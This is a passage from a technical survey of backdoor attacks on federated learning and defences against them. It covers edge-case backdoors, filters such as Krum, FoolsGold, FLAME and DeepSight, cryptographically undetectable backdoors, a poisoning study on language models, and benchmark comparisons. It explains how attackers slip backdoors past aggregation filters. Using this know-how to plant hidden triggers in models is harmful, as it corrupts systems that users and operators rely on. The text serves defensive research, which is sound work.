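Wang and colleagues compared attackers who only corrupted their training data with attackers who also controlled the update they sent and kept it close to the shared model. They tested the defences on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and a set of tweets, with one attacker in every tenth round. Once the attackers who controlled their updates had tuned the limit on how far those updates could move from the shared model, they got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and weak noise.

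Clipping failed even with a bound of 2 on EMNIST, tighter than the bound of 3 that had largely stopped Sun and colleagues' attacker in every round. The main difference is that no honest client held the rare 7s, so honest training did little to undo the attacker's small steps, and they could add up.

Krum made the attack stronger, because any malicious update it selects replaces all the honest ones. Krum and Multi-Krum worked better against attackers who only corrupted their data. Training on the mixed data usually produced long updates, which both rules rejected on CIFAR-10. On the tweets, Krum still kept the backdoor out, but Multi-Krum did not. Clipping and the geometric median slowed these attackers but did not stop them.

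The attack became weaker when honest clients held some of the rare inputs with correct labels. It was still fairly strong when they held half of these inputs, and much weaker when they held 90 per cent. A reviewer was surprised that equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels did not weaken it more, and suggested that the two kinds might be distributed differently among the clients. One attacker can devote much of his update to the backdoor, while each honest client may have only a few of the rare examples.

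Wang and colleagues also found it harder to plant the CIFAR-10 backdoor in a network with half as many channels per layer, and easier in a wider one. This supports the conjecture that backdoors use spare capacity. But a smaller network is a weak defence because it also does worse on the main task.

Wang and colleagues conclude that attackers need to make up only 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients. That means one or two clients in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but 50,000 to 100,000 in a network of ten million phones. Attackers who took part less often, down to one round in a hundred, still planted the backdoor if training continued long enough.

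### Honest clients that a defence shuts out

A defence that stops an edge-case backdoor may also stop honest clients from teaching the model about the same inputs. Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly as aeroplanes. Krum never selected an update from any of these 11 clients. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted their updates, but only when several of the honest clients were in the same round.

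In another test, Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes, all correctly labelled. All clients took part in each round, and the attacker poisoned his data for 50 rounds. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected the client with the WOW pictures, and the model was bad at recognising those planes. Without a defence, the model learned both the honest client's planes and the backdoor. They measured the difference with an "accuracy parity" ratio, the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest. The ratio is 1 when the model is equally accurate for all clients, and it was lower with Krum than without a defence.

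The result for Krum is weaker evidence than it seems, because Krum keeps only one update per round. If it chose at random among 90 clients, there would be about a 57 per cent chance that it never chose a given client in 50 rounds. The result for Multi-Krum is stronger evidence, because Multi-Krum normally keeps most of the updates.

Noise was also unfair to clients with unusual data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with several noise levels, adding noise to the shared model kept the backdoor out but lowered overall accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on the dataset's own aeroplanes. An operator who measures only attack success and average accuracy will not notice this difference.

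### A trigger as an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument about training on a single pooled dataset. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on, so the hat works as a trigger even though every label is correct. Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

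Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. They support this with examples and do not prove a formal theorem. They also list the assumptions behind existing defences and explain how each can fail:

- Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal features. An attacker who knows this can make them blend in.
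- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which a hat does not.
- Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean data. Correctly labelled poisoned examples can break this assumption.
- Certified defences need every important feature to appear in more examples than the attacker can change. Many useful features are too rare for that, so these defences can tolerate only a few poisoned examples without losing much accuracy.

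Khaddaj and colleagues' own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with the feature (for instance, how clearly it prefers their label) when $k$ such examples are in the training set. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the effect of one more example. To illustrate this, they added a red square to one per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. A federated server cannot repeat this test because it does not have the examples. The assumption is also awkward for honest clients with rare data, since Khaddaj and colleagues' own example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, where each additional picture improves accuracy quickly.

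*EX-RAY* (2021) describes a method meant to separate planted triggers from natural ones by comparing the features in a trigger with those that distinguish the two classes involved. The paper reports effective detection even when the triggers were natural objects. This does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, because the method depends on an assumption about how natural triggers differ from planted ones.

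### Backdoored weights close to the honest ones

Wang and colleagues also tried to prove that backdoors are unavoidable. Their main theorem is based on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. If the attacker's chosen inputs can be changed in this way, then under certain conditions a small change to the model's weights makes it misclassify the unchanged inputs.

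Take one layer with weights $W$ that receives the vector $x$ for a rare input. Suppose a slight change to the input turns this vector into $x + e$ and produces the wrong answer. The attacker needs new weights $W'$ such that

$$W'x = W(x+e)$$

for each rare input, and $W'x = Wx$ for each ordinary one. The later layers then receive exactly what they would have received from the altered input, and nothing changes for ordinary inputs. If no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1, the smallest such change satisfies

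$$\lVert W' - W\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho},$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds the size of the input changes and $k$ is the number of rare inputs. The number $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the layer's input vectors for all examples. It is close to zero if one of these vectors is nearly a combination of the others.

A layer with two inputs and one output shows why rare inputs are easier targets. Suppose an ordinary example is (1, 0), a rare one is (0, 1), and an attacker wants to lower the rare example's score by 0.3. The attacker can lower the second weight by 0.3, which does not affect the ordinary example's score. If the rare example were (0.9, 0.1), closer to the ordinary one, the attacker would have to lower the second weight by 3 to do the same. If (1, 1) were also an ordinary example, any change to the weights would change the score of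 at least one ordinary example.

This last case is the usual one in practice. The theorem requires $\rho$ to be above zero, so the number of examples cannot exceed the number of inputs to the layer. The last layer of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 512 inputs, while the dataset has 50,000 training images. The attacker's 784 training images of Southwest planes (196 photographs with three rotated copies of each) would alone be too many. A reviewer also doubted the condition, because a network's internal vectors tend to be highly correlated. But the model is not necessarily safe when the condition fails, because the construction keeps the layer's output exactly the same for every ordinary example, while a real attacker only needs the final answers to stay the same.

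Wang and colleagues infer from their theorem that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. But the theorem shows only that backdoored weights exist, which is true of any network large enough to memorise false labels. The server only has to keep training from reaching those weights. This is harder when they are close to the current model, because an attacker can reach them with fewer clipped updates. Even then, the attacker needs enough rounds, and honest training must not move the model back.

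### How hard it is to check a finished model

An operator who accepts that a backdoor can get in might look for it after training. Wang and colleagues give two propositions on why this is hard. In both, the operator compares the trained network $f$ with the correct function $g$, and any input on which they differ counts as a backdoor.

The first proposition is that deciding whether $f$ and $g$ agree on all inputs is NP-hard. The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard problem that asks whether a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, can all be true at once. For any such list, Wang and colleagues build a small network that outputs zero for every input unless the conditions can all be met. Deciding whether the network always outputs zero would therefore solve the 3-SAT problem, and no known method does this quickly in all cases.

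The proof is sound, but it covers only the worst case. Modern programs can easily solve many large 3-SAT puzzles, and trained networks may have little in common with networks built to encode such puzzles. An operator also doesn't need to find every difference between the model and the correct function, since most differences are ordinary mistakes, and an operator who had the correct function could use it instead of the model.

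The second proposition concerns backdoors in a region so small that a search guided by gradients will almost certainly miss it. Assume that the data are uniform on $[0,1]^n$, and let $\bar{x}$ be the mean of an input's $n$ coordinates. Wang and colleagues compare

$$f(x) = \max(\bar{x} - 1,\, 0), \qquad g(x) = \max(\bar{x} - \tfrac12,\, 0).$$

The first function is always zero, and the second is positive when $\bar{x}$ is above 1/2. They call the probability of this region exponentially small, and in the appendix they put it at no more than $e^{-n/2}$. This is wrong, because by symmetry the mean of uniform numbers is above 1/2 exactly half the time. The inequality they use, Hoeffding's, is

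$$\Pr\left[\bar{x} \ge \tfrac12 + t\right] \le e^{-2nt^2},$$

which for $t = 0$ gives only the trivial bound of 1. A search from a random starting point would land in the supposedly hidden region half the time.

A higher threshold repairs the proof. If $g$ becomes positive only above 3/4, then $t = 1/4$ and the probability is at most $e^{-n/8}$, which is less than $10^{-42}$ for images of 784 pixels. The corrected proposition still has little bearing on real models. A reviewer asked how strong the assumption of uniform data was, and natural images are far from uniform. Anyone who reads the two functions can also see that their thresholds differ. Another reviewer asked whether the rare inputs in the experiments were really so improbable. They can hardly be, because an attacker gains nothing from a natural trigger that never occurs.

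### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

There are stronger results for an attacker who controls all of training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, without the bank finding out.

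One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a part to the network that treats some of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, this part overrides the normal answer. Inputs almost never contain a valid signature by chance, so accuracy does not change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. However, this construction is not designed to hide the added part from someone who inspects the network.

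In another construction, the backdoor remains hidden even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training. The company trains exactly as agreed but draws these weights from a rigged distribution. To tell them from genuinely random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The company can then flip the classifier's answer by adding a secret vector to the input. Anyone who sees the same input with and without this vector can work out the vector and use it too.

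In federated learning, the server usually chooses the network and its starting weights, so these constructions describe a dishonest server better than a dishonest client. A client cannot add new parts to the network or choose its initial random numbers. A dishonest client could try to use model replacement to insert weights that contain a signature check, but clipping would prevent this in a single round. The proofs do not show that the client could build such a check from small updates that the server averages with honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical tests find traces of them.

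Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also let the attacker choose the model directly in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In their game, the attacker chooses a function with a backdoor that must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. They proved that with unlimited computing time, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning for some classes, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. The game does not cover edge-case attackers, because they choose their own inputs.

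A more recent result favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on these labels plants a backdoor, the training procedure has in effect learned the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same procedure and as many labelled examples can learn that rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

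Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the sequence, the models applied the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions, both accuracies stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, but a federated server usually has none. It also does not cover clients who choose their updates directly.

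### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that runs the suspect model on random inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the original input.

Suppose the correct answer is $y = 2x + 1$. The model is right almost everywhere, but an attacker has made it answer 100 at $x = 5$. To get the answer at $x = 5$, the user asks the model about two random points instead, say 1 and 3. The answers are 3 and 7, and the line through these two points gives 11 at $x = 5$, which is correct. The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, so a few false answers do no harm. The attacker cannot predict which points the user will ask about.

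The method picks random points on a straight line through the original input. These points are often far from that input, so small errors grow. With $n$ input variables, the basic version can guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ only if the suspect model is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For 1,000 variables, that is 1/20,000 of the error the user is willing to accept.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. They make no security assumption about the suspect model, since the user can check its average accuracy with a few random examples. But they assume that the correct answers nearly follow one of these simple forms and that the distribution of inputs is known. Nobody has shown this for photographs or text. They describe the work as preliminary evidence that such techniques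 might one day help with real models.

The method also cannot distinguish a backdoor from a genuine exception. If 100 really were the correct answer at $x = 5$, the user would still get 11. The method guarantees an answer that the attacker did not choose, but that answer may be wrong for a rare input, which would again harm the clerk with the unusual 1s.

### Which results apply to a malicious client

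The results differ in how firmly they are established and in how much control the attacker needs:

| Result | Support | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| An average can hide total failure on rare inputs | proved | anything |
| No rule can accept unique honest data and reject an attacker's identical data | proved, if the server has no other information | one client's data |
| Comparing two networks on all inputs is NP-hard | proved for the worst case | the finished model |
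| Backdoored weights lie close to the honest ones | conditional on having few examples per layer | one layer's weights |
| Nobody can detect certain backdoors | conditional on cryptographic assumptions | all of training, or its random numbers |
| No efficient defence exists for very rich classes of functions | conditional on obfuscation | the finished model |
| A user can remove backdoors without detecting them | conditional on simple correct answers | the finished model |
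| A defender can reconstruct backdoors planted through labels | conditional on having labelled triggers | training labels |
| Planted triggers look like ordinary features | argued from examples | some of the training data |
| Edge-case backdoors pass clipping, Krum and the geometric median | empirical | one client in every tenth round |
| Krum and Multi-Krum shut out honest clients with unusual data | empirical | nothing |

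The cryptographic results assume an attacker with far more control than a client has, so they do not show that federated learning cannot be defended against its clients. The argument about identical data requires only one client and no cryptography, but it applies only to inputs that the server knows about solely from that client's reports. A defence can still work when honest clients hold similar inputs, or when the attacker's update differs from anything an honest client would send.

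## Filters built to catch backdoored updates (2018–2025)

A server can keep a backdoor out if the attacker's update differs measurably from those of honest clients. Krum and the median guard against updates or values far from the rest, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without sending such outliers. From 2018, researchers designed filters around more specific signs, such as updates that resemble each other too closely or training data with too few labels. Each filter relies on an assumption about honest clients and fails when that assumption is false.

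### Attackers who resemble each other

The false clients in a Sybil attack usually share one goal, so their updates point in similar directions. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, a filter based on this similarity. The paper first tested the attack on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding all the images of one digit. Adding one client with 1s labelled as 7s made the model read 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s. With two such clients, the figure rose to 96.2 per cent, because they outnumbered the only honest client with 1s.

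FoolsGold gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 in every round:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. For every pair of clients $i$ and $j$, it computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of these sums. It also notes each client's highest similarity to any other, $v_i$.
3. An honest client may resemble an attacker by chance. If $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$, which reduces the penalty for client $i$.
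4. The client's weight is $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. The server pushes the weights towards the extremes by replacing $\alpha_i$ with
$$\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right),$$
cut off at 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the value in the experiments, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

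Suppose the attackers have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest client's closest match is an attacker, at 0.3. Step 3 lowers the 0.3 to $0.3 \times 0.3/0.98 = 0.09$. After step 4, the honest client has a weight of 1 and each attacker about 0.022. With 990 attackers, their combined weight would still be about 22, more than twice that of ten honest clients. Step 5 prevents this by setting the attackers' weights to zero. Fung and colleagues tested this case on MNIST, and FoolsGold blocked the attack while accuracy stayed high. When they left out step 5, the attack succeeded.

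With the defence from Fung and colleagues, the server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers, and a larger group is easier to recognise. In their tests, Multi-Krum failed once more than a third of the clients were malicious, even though it was given the exact number. They also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, with five attackers among ten honest clients. Their defence kept the attack success rate below one per cent in every combination, for both digit and face data.

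FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplices sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggested adding Multi-Krum, and the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five at the same time. Attackers who know the rule can also make their updates look different from each other, though this reduces their influence. In one test on MNIST, they would have needed at least ten malicious clients for every honest client with the targeted digit. FoolsGold also requires the server to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation, and the server needs lasting identifiers to add up each client's updates over time.

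### Votes on the sign of each weight

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, compared updates one weight at a time. The server counts how many clients want to raise a weight and how many want to lower it. If one side leads by at least a threshold $\theta$, the server applies the mean update as usual. Otherwise it applies the mean with the opposite sign. For weight $j$, the server's step size is

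$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \ge \theta,\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose four of 20 clients are malicious and $\theta = 8$. One weight matters only for the backdoor, so the honest clients have no shared reason to raise or lower it. Eight happen to raise it by 0.01 and eight lower it by 0.01, while all four attackers raise it by 0.05. The mean change is $+0.01$, but the lead is only four votes, below $\theta$, so the server lowers the weight by 0.01 and moves the model away from the backdoor.

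The threshold has to be higher than the number of attackers, or they could win the vote wherever the honest clients are evenly split. Ozdayi and colleagues give a range that would be 5 to 16 in this example, but the top of that range is too high. If the four attackers vote against all 16 honest clients, the lead is 12, so with $\theta = 13$ the server would reverse a change that every honest client voted for. An attacker could use this for untargeted poisoning.

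The main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, divided at random among the clients, a tenth of which were malicious. The attackers wanted the model to classify images of sandals with a small plus sign in the corner as sneakers.

| Aggregation | Attack success rate, per cent | Main-task accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100 | 93.4 |
| FedAvg with clipping and noise | 100 | 93.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 100 | 92.8 |
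| FoolsGold | 100 | 93.1 |
| FedAvg with robust learning rate | 0 | 92.9 |

Ozdayi and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's failure to the similarity of the honest clients' data, which led it to give every client nearly the same weight. Fung and colleagues did not see this problem when clients' data overlapped, but their attackers changed the labels of a whole class, which leaves a clearer mark than adding a small pattern to half the images of one class. FoolsGold also failed on the EMNIST digits, where the writers' data do differ. The server picked one per cent of the writers in each of 500 rounds, so each writer took part only about five times and FoolsGold had little history to compare.

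On CIFAR-10, with four attackers among 40 clients, the robust learning rate reduced attack success from 88.6 to 9.0 per cent and lowered accuracy by about two points. Accuracy fell further with more attackers, because the threshold had to rise with their number. On Fashion-MNIST, with 40 per cent of clients malicious, the backdoor still failed completely, but accuracy was 82.5 per cent instead of 92.7. In one appendix result, with a copyright logo as the trigger and neither clipping nor noise, attack success was 98.7 per cent, although it was close to zero in nearly all the neighbouring settings. The outlier may be a misprint or a single failed run.

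Because reversing so many changes slows training, Ozdayi and colleagues tried turning the rule on only when the model had nearly finished learning. On Fashion-MNIST, this removed a fully working backdoor within 83 rounds. On the writers' digits, attack success fell from 99 to 2 per cent but then climbed back to 45. Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 fixed this. They also proved a convergence bound, but it includes a term that does not shrink with more training, so it does not show that the model approaches a good solution.

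The rule assumes that honest clients mostly agree on which way a useful weight should move. If only three clients use a certain dialect word, they will lose the vote on the weights that matter only for that word, and the server will move those weights the wrong way. Under FedAvg, the three clients' updates would have moved them slightly the right way.

### What an update reveals about its training data

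DeepSight, a 2022 filter, has the server infer what kind of data each client trained on. The last layer of a classifier has a separate group of weights for each label, and training on many examples of one label changes that label's group most. The server measures the change in each group. It also feeds random inputs to every returned model and compares the outputs with those of the shared model, because clients with similar data shift the outputs in similar ways. It clusters the clients by these measurements and discards clusters in which many updates seem to come from data with few labels. It then clips the remaining updates and averages them.

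DeepSight assumes that an attacker concentrates on the backdoor and so trains on less varied data than an honest client. The attacker can mix in ordinary examples to look more honest, but this weakens the backdoor. Honest clients may also have data covering very few labels. In Fung and colleagues' first experiment, each honest client held examples of only one digit. This is the easiest case for FoolsGold, but DeepSight would flag every honest client as suspicious.

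### Angles between updates

FLAME, also from 2022, combines three measures:

1. The server computes the angle between every pair of updates, clusters the clients by these angles, and keeps only a cluster that contains more than half of them.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates in that round.
3. It averages them and adds noise in proportion to the median length.

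An attacker cannot change the angles by scaling his update, and clipping removes the scaling. The clipping bound shrinks as honest updates become shorter during training, whereas Sun and colleagues had used a fixed bound. The noise is meant to remove what remains of a backdoor, and the first two steps should let the server add less noise.

The clustering works only if a backdoored update points in a clearly different direction from honest ones. Suppose an attacker trains mostly on ordinary data, and the backdoor adds a component at right angles to the rest of his update and a tenth as long. This turns the update by only about six degrees. The angle between updates from two honest clients with different data may be much larger.

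AlignIns (2025) measures the direction of each client's update in two ways. The server calculates the cosine similarity between the update and the current shared model. It also takes the update's largest entries and calculates what share of them have the same sign as the majority of clients. If that share is about 90 per cent for most clients, a client at 60 per cent stands out. The server rejects clients that are far from the median on either measure, then clips and averages the remaining updates.

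The second measure resembles the vote in the robust learning rate, but the server uses it to reject whole updates, not to reverse the changes to individual weights. Looking only at large entries keeps thousands of tiny, random changes from hiding a disagreement. AlignIns relies on an honest majority whose scores lie close together, and an honest client with unusual data may score low on both measures.

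### Attacks that leave less to find

*Neurotoxin* (2022) describes an attack that avoids the parameters honest clients change most and places the backdoor in those they seldom change. Later honest training then overwrites less of the backdoor, and that overwriting had helped clipping succeed. A filter that concentrates on the largest changes may also miss part of the backdoor.

A3FL and IBA, both from 2023, optimise the trigger. A model initially has no association between a fixed trigger, such as a white square, and the attacker's chosen answer, so the attacker's updates have to create all of it. An optimised trigger already pushes the current model towards that answer, so the weights need to change less and the update can look more like an honest one.

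*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that optimised triggers succeeded on up to 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned anything. No filter could have prevented these errors, because there was no malicious update to reject. The images carrying the trigger are in effect adversarial examples, so the attack success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate on an unpoisoned model.

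### Testing defences under the same conditions

Dao and colleagues built BackFed, a shared set of test programs, because earlier studies were hard to compare. Those studies differed even in whether the attackers shared one dataset, and some of the published code contained errors. The code for A3FL allowed pixel values outside the possible range, and the attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this. *Neurotoxin*'s experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same examples.

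BackFed includes 14 attacks and 17 defences, one of which runs on the clients. For the main comparison, Dao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. They also used the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, with 3,550 writers and 30 per round. Ten per cent of the clients were malicious, and each poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in every training batch. The attackers did not know the aggregation rule, so these tests are milder than those with a fully informed attacker.

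Dao and colleagues began with a model trained by FedAvg and ran each defence on it for a while without attackers. In the repeated attacks, malicious clients then poisoned the model over 300 rounds, whenever the server picked them. In the one-time attack, they took part in a single round and scaled up their updates for model replacement. The table gives attack success in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

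| Rule | Repeated, fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, A3FL, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, IBA, CIFAR-10 | Repeated, edge cases, handwriting | One-time, CIFAR-10 | One-time, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 87.6 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 90.0 | 100 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Median | 59.5 | 98.9 | 100 | 88.5 | 49.8 | 0.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 100 | 100 | 93.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
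| Krum | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100 | 96.5 | 75.8 | 0.6 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The median and the trimmed mean gave little protection against repeated attacks. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the small share of poisoned examples, which keeps a malicious update close to the honest ones. Both rules did better against the one-time attack, where scaling made the malicious updates stand out.

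The fixed trigger even had a higher success rate under the trimmed mean than under FedAvg, but that rate stayed above 50 per cent for only 20 rounds after the attack, compared with 263 under FedAvg. Step sizes may explain part of this. In a separate test, Dao and colleagues found that when the server takes larger steps, a backdoor enters the model faster and disappears faster once the attack ends. If the trimmed mean was taking larger steps than FedAvg, the comparison is weaker evidence about trimming than it seems.

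Dao and colleagues conclude that Krum is reliable against repeated attacks and fails against one-time attacks, but the table supports this only in part. Krum stopped the repeated fixed trigger, but IBA succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, and nearly all the edge cases succeeded on handwriting. Against the one-time attack, Krum failed on CIFAR-10 but not on handwriting. According to Dao and colleagues, Krum failed because the attackers' scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so it selected one of them. This explanation requires several attackers in the same round, since a single scaled update would have no close neighbours.

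The robust learning rate has the best figures in the table, but this may be partly because the model had learned little. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without attackers, accuracy was 74.8 per cent with FedAvg, 27.9 with the robust learning rate and 10.2 with FoolsGold. Ozdayi and colleagues had lost less than one point of accuracy with the robust learning rate on Fashion-MNIST, where the honest clients had similar data and could agree on most weights. The figures in the table are also averages, and on CIFAR-10 every repeated attack against the robust learning rate reached 100 per cent success in at least one round.

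BackFed also measures how well filters identify malicious updates. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger, FLAME caught 11.5 per cent of the malicious updates, and only 4.1 per cent of the updates it rejected were malicious. When ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten, a round with any attackers contains about 1.5 of them on average, so about 15 per cent of updates rejected at random would be malicious. FLAME's 4.1 per cent is worse than chance, which suggests that the attackers' updates were closer to the majority than many honest ones.

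DeepSight caught 10.4 per cent of the malicious updates in the same CIFAR-10 test, but 93.7 per cent on handwriting. This fits its assumption about labels, because the uneven division of CIFAR-10 probably gave many honest clients as large a share of one label as the attackers had, while most writers produce many different characters. Even so, in rounds without attackers, DeepSight rejected 25.6 per cent of updates and FLAME rejected 39.3 per cent.

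Multi-Krum was the best filter on CIFAR-10, partly because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. It caught more than 80 per cent of them in every attack. This reduced attack success to 12.2 per cent with a fixed trigger, but A3FL and IBA, which optimise their triggers, still reached 60.5 and 100 per cent. Dao and colleagues write that all the filters lost their ability to detect these two attacks, but Multi-Krum still detected most of the malicious updates. Either the few it missed were enough for the attacks to succeed, or the optimised triggers worked almost without them. The published results do not include AlignIns.

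### How honest clients' training settings change the result

Attack success also depends on settings unrelated to defence. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, compared the settings in 15 attack papers and found that researchers had varied the attackers' training far more than the honest clients'. For example, the number of passes over the local data ranged from one to 15 for attackers but was nearly always two for honest clients.

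A simple model shows why this matters. Let a share $\delta$ of the clients be malicious, and let each client take one training step. Honest clients use the learning rate (step size) $\eta_h$ and attackers use $\eta_a$. The shared model then changes by

$$-(1-\delta)\,\eta_h \nabla L_h - \delta\,\eta_a \nabla L_a,$$

where $L_h$ is the honest clients' loss and $L_a$ the attackers'. If the two gradients are equally long and point in opposite directions, the attackers prevail when $\delta\eta_a > (1-\delta)\eta_h$. With ten per cent of clients malicious, $\eta_a$ has to be more than nine times $\eta_h$. Reducing the honest learning rate helps the attacker as much as raising his own.

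In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped to 0.002 when the attack began. According to the formula, an attacker would then need a learning rate above 0.018, compared with 0.18 if the honest clients used 0.02. When Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with a constant honest rate of 0.02, attack success measured after the attack ended fell by about 42 per cent, and main-task accuracy fell by up to 9.7 per cent.

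Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and plain FedAvg. Besides A3FL, they tested Chameleon, which makes poisoned images resemble the target class inside the network; DarkFed, which needs no data from the real task; and FCBA, which divides the trigger among several clients. For each honest setting, they varied the attackers' setting and recorded the highest attack success rate. The table shows how many percentage points this maximum fell.

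| Change in honest clients' training | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Passes over local data from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training. It made little difference to A3FL during the attack, but it cut how long the backdoor stayed above 50 per cent afterwards by 95.6 per cent. Smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) also weakened most of the attacks.

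Lachnit and Karame looked for one combination of settings that works against all four attacks. They recommend a learning rate of 0.15, ten passes over the data and batches of 32. With no other defence, these settings reduced A3FL's success by 10.3 points during the attack and 51.5 points afterwards, against an attacker who tuned all his own settings in response. Main-task accuracy fell by at most five points when there was no attack. The experiments cover only image classification, so the best values for a language model may be quite different.

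The recommended settings save communication, but phones would have to do more computing. The paper argues that the settings add no computing because the model reached 80 per cent accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each client now makes ten passes over its data per round instead of two. Over the whole training run, each client slot therefore requires 1,640 passes instead of 494, more than three times as much work.

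In 2025, Dao and colleagues found FoolsGold useless against A3FL, and Lachnit and Karame also measured a 95.0 per cent success rate for the attack when honest clients used the original settings. Lachnit and Karame nevertheless call FoolsGold more effective than commonly reported. With their recommended settings for honest clients, A3FL's success rate was 52.5 per cent when the attacker tuned the attack settings one at a time and 72.8 per cent when the attacker tuned them together. Main-task accuracy was about 85 per cent in all three cases. A gap of 20 or 40 points between two published defences can therefore come entirely from how the honest clients trained.

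## Defences with a proof for each prediction (2021–2023)

How well a filter works depends on the attack, the clients' data and even the honest clients' learning rate. From 2021, researchers built defences that provide certificates. A certificate is a proof that the model would give the same answer for a particular input, whatever up to $m$ clients did during training.

More exactly, let $F(C, x)$ be the label that the system predicts for input $x$ after training with the clients $C$. The certified level of $x$ is the largest $m$ for which

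$$F(C', x) = F(C, x)$$

for every $C'$ that turns at most $m$ of the clients malicious. Certified accuracy at $m$ is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and whose certified level is at least $m$. No attack by $m$ clients can push accuracy on the test set below this figure.

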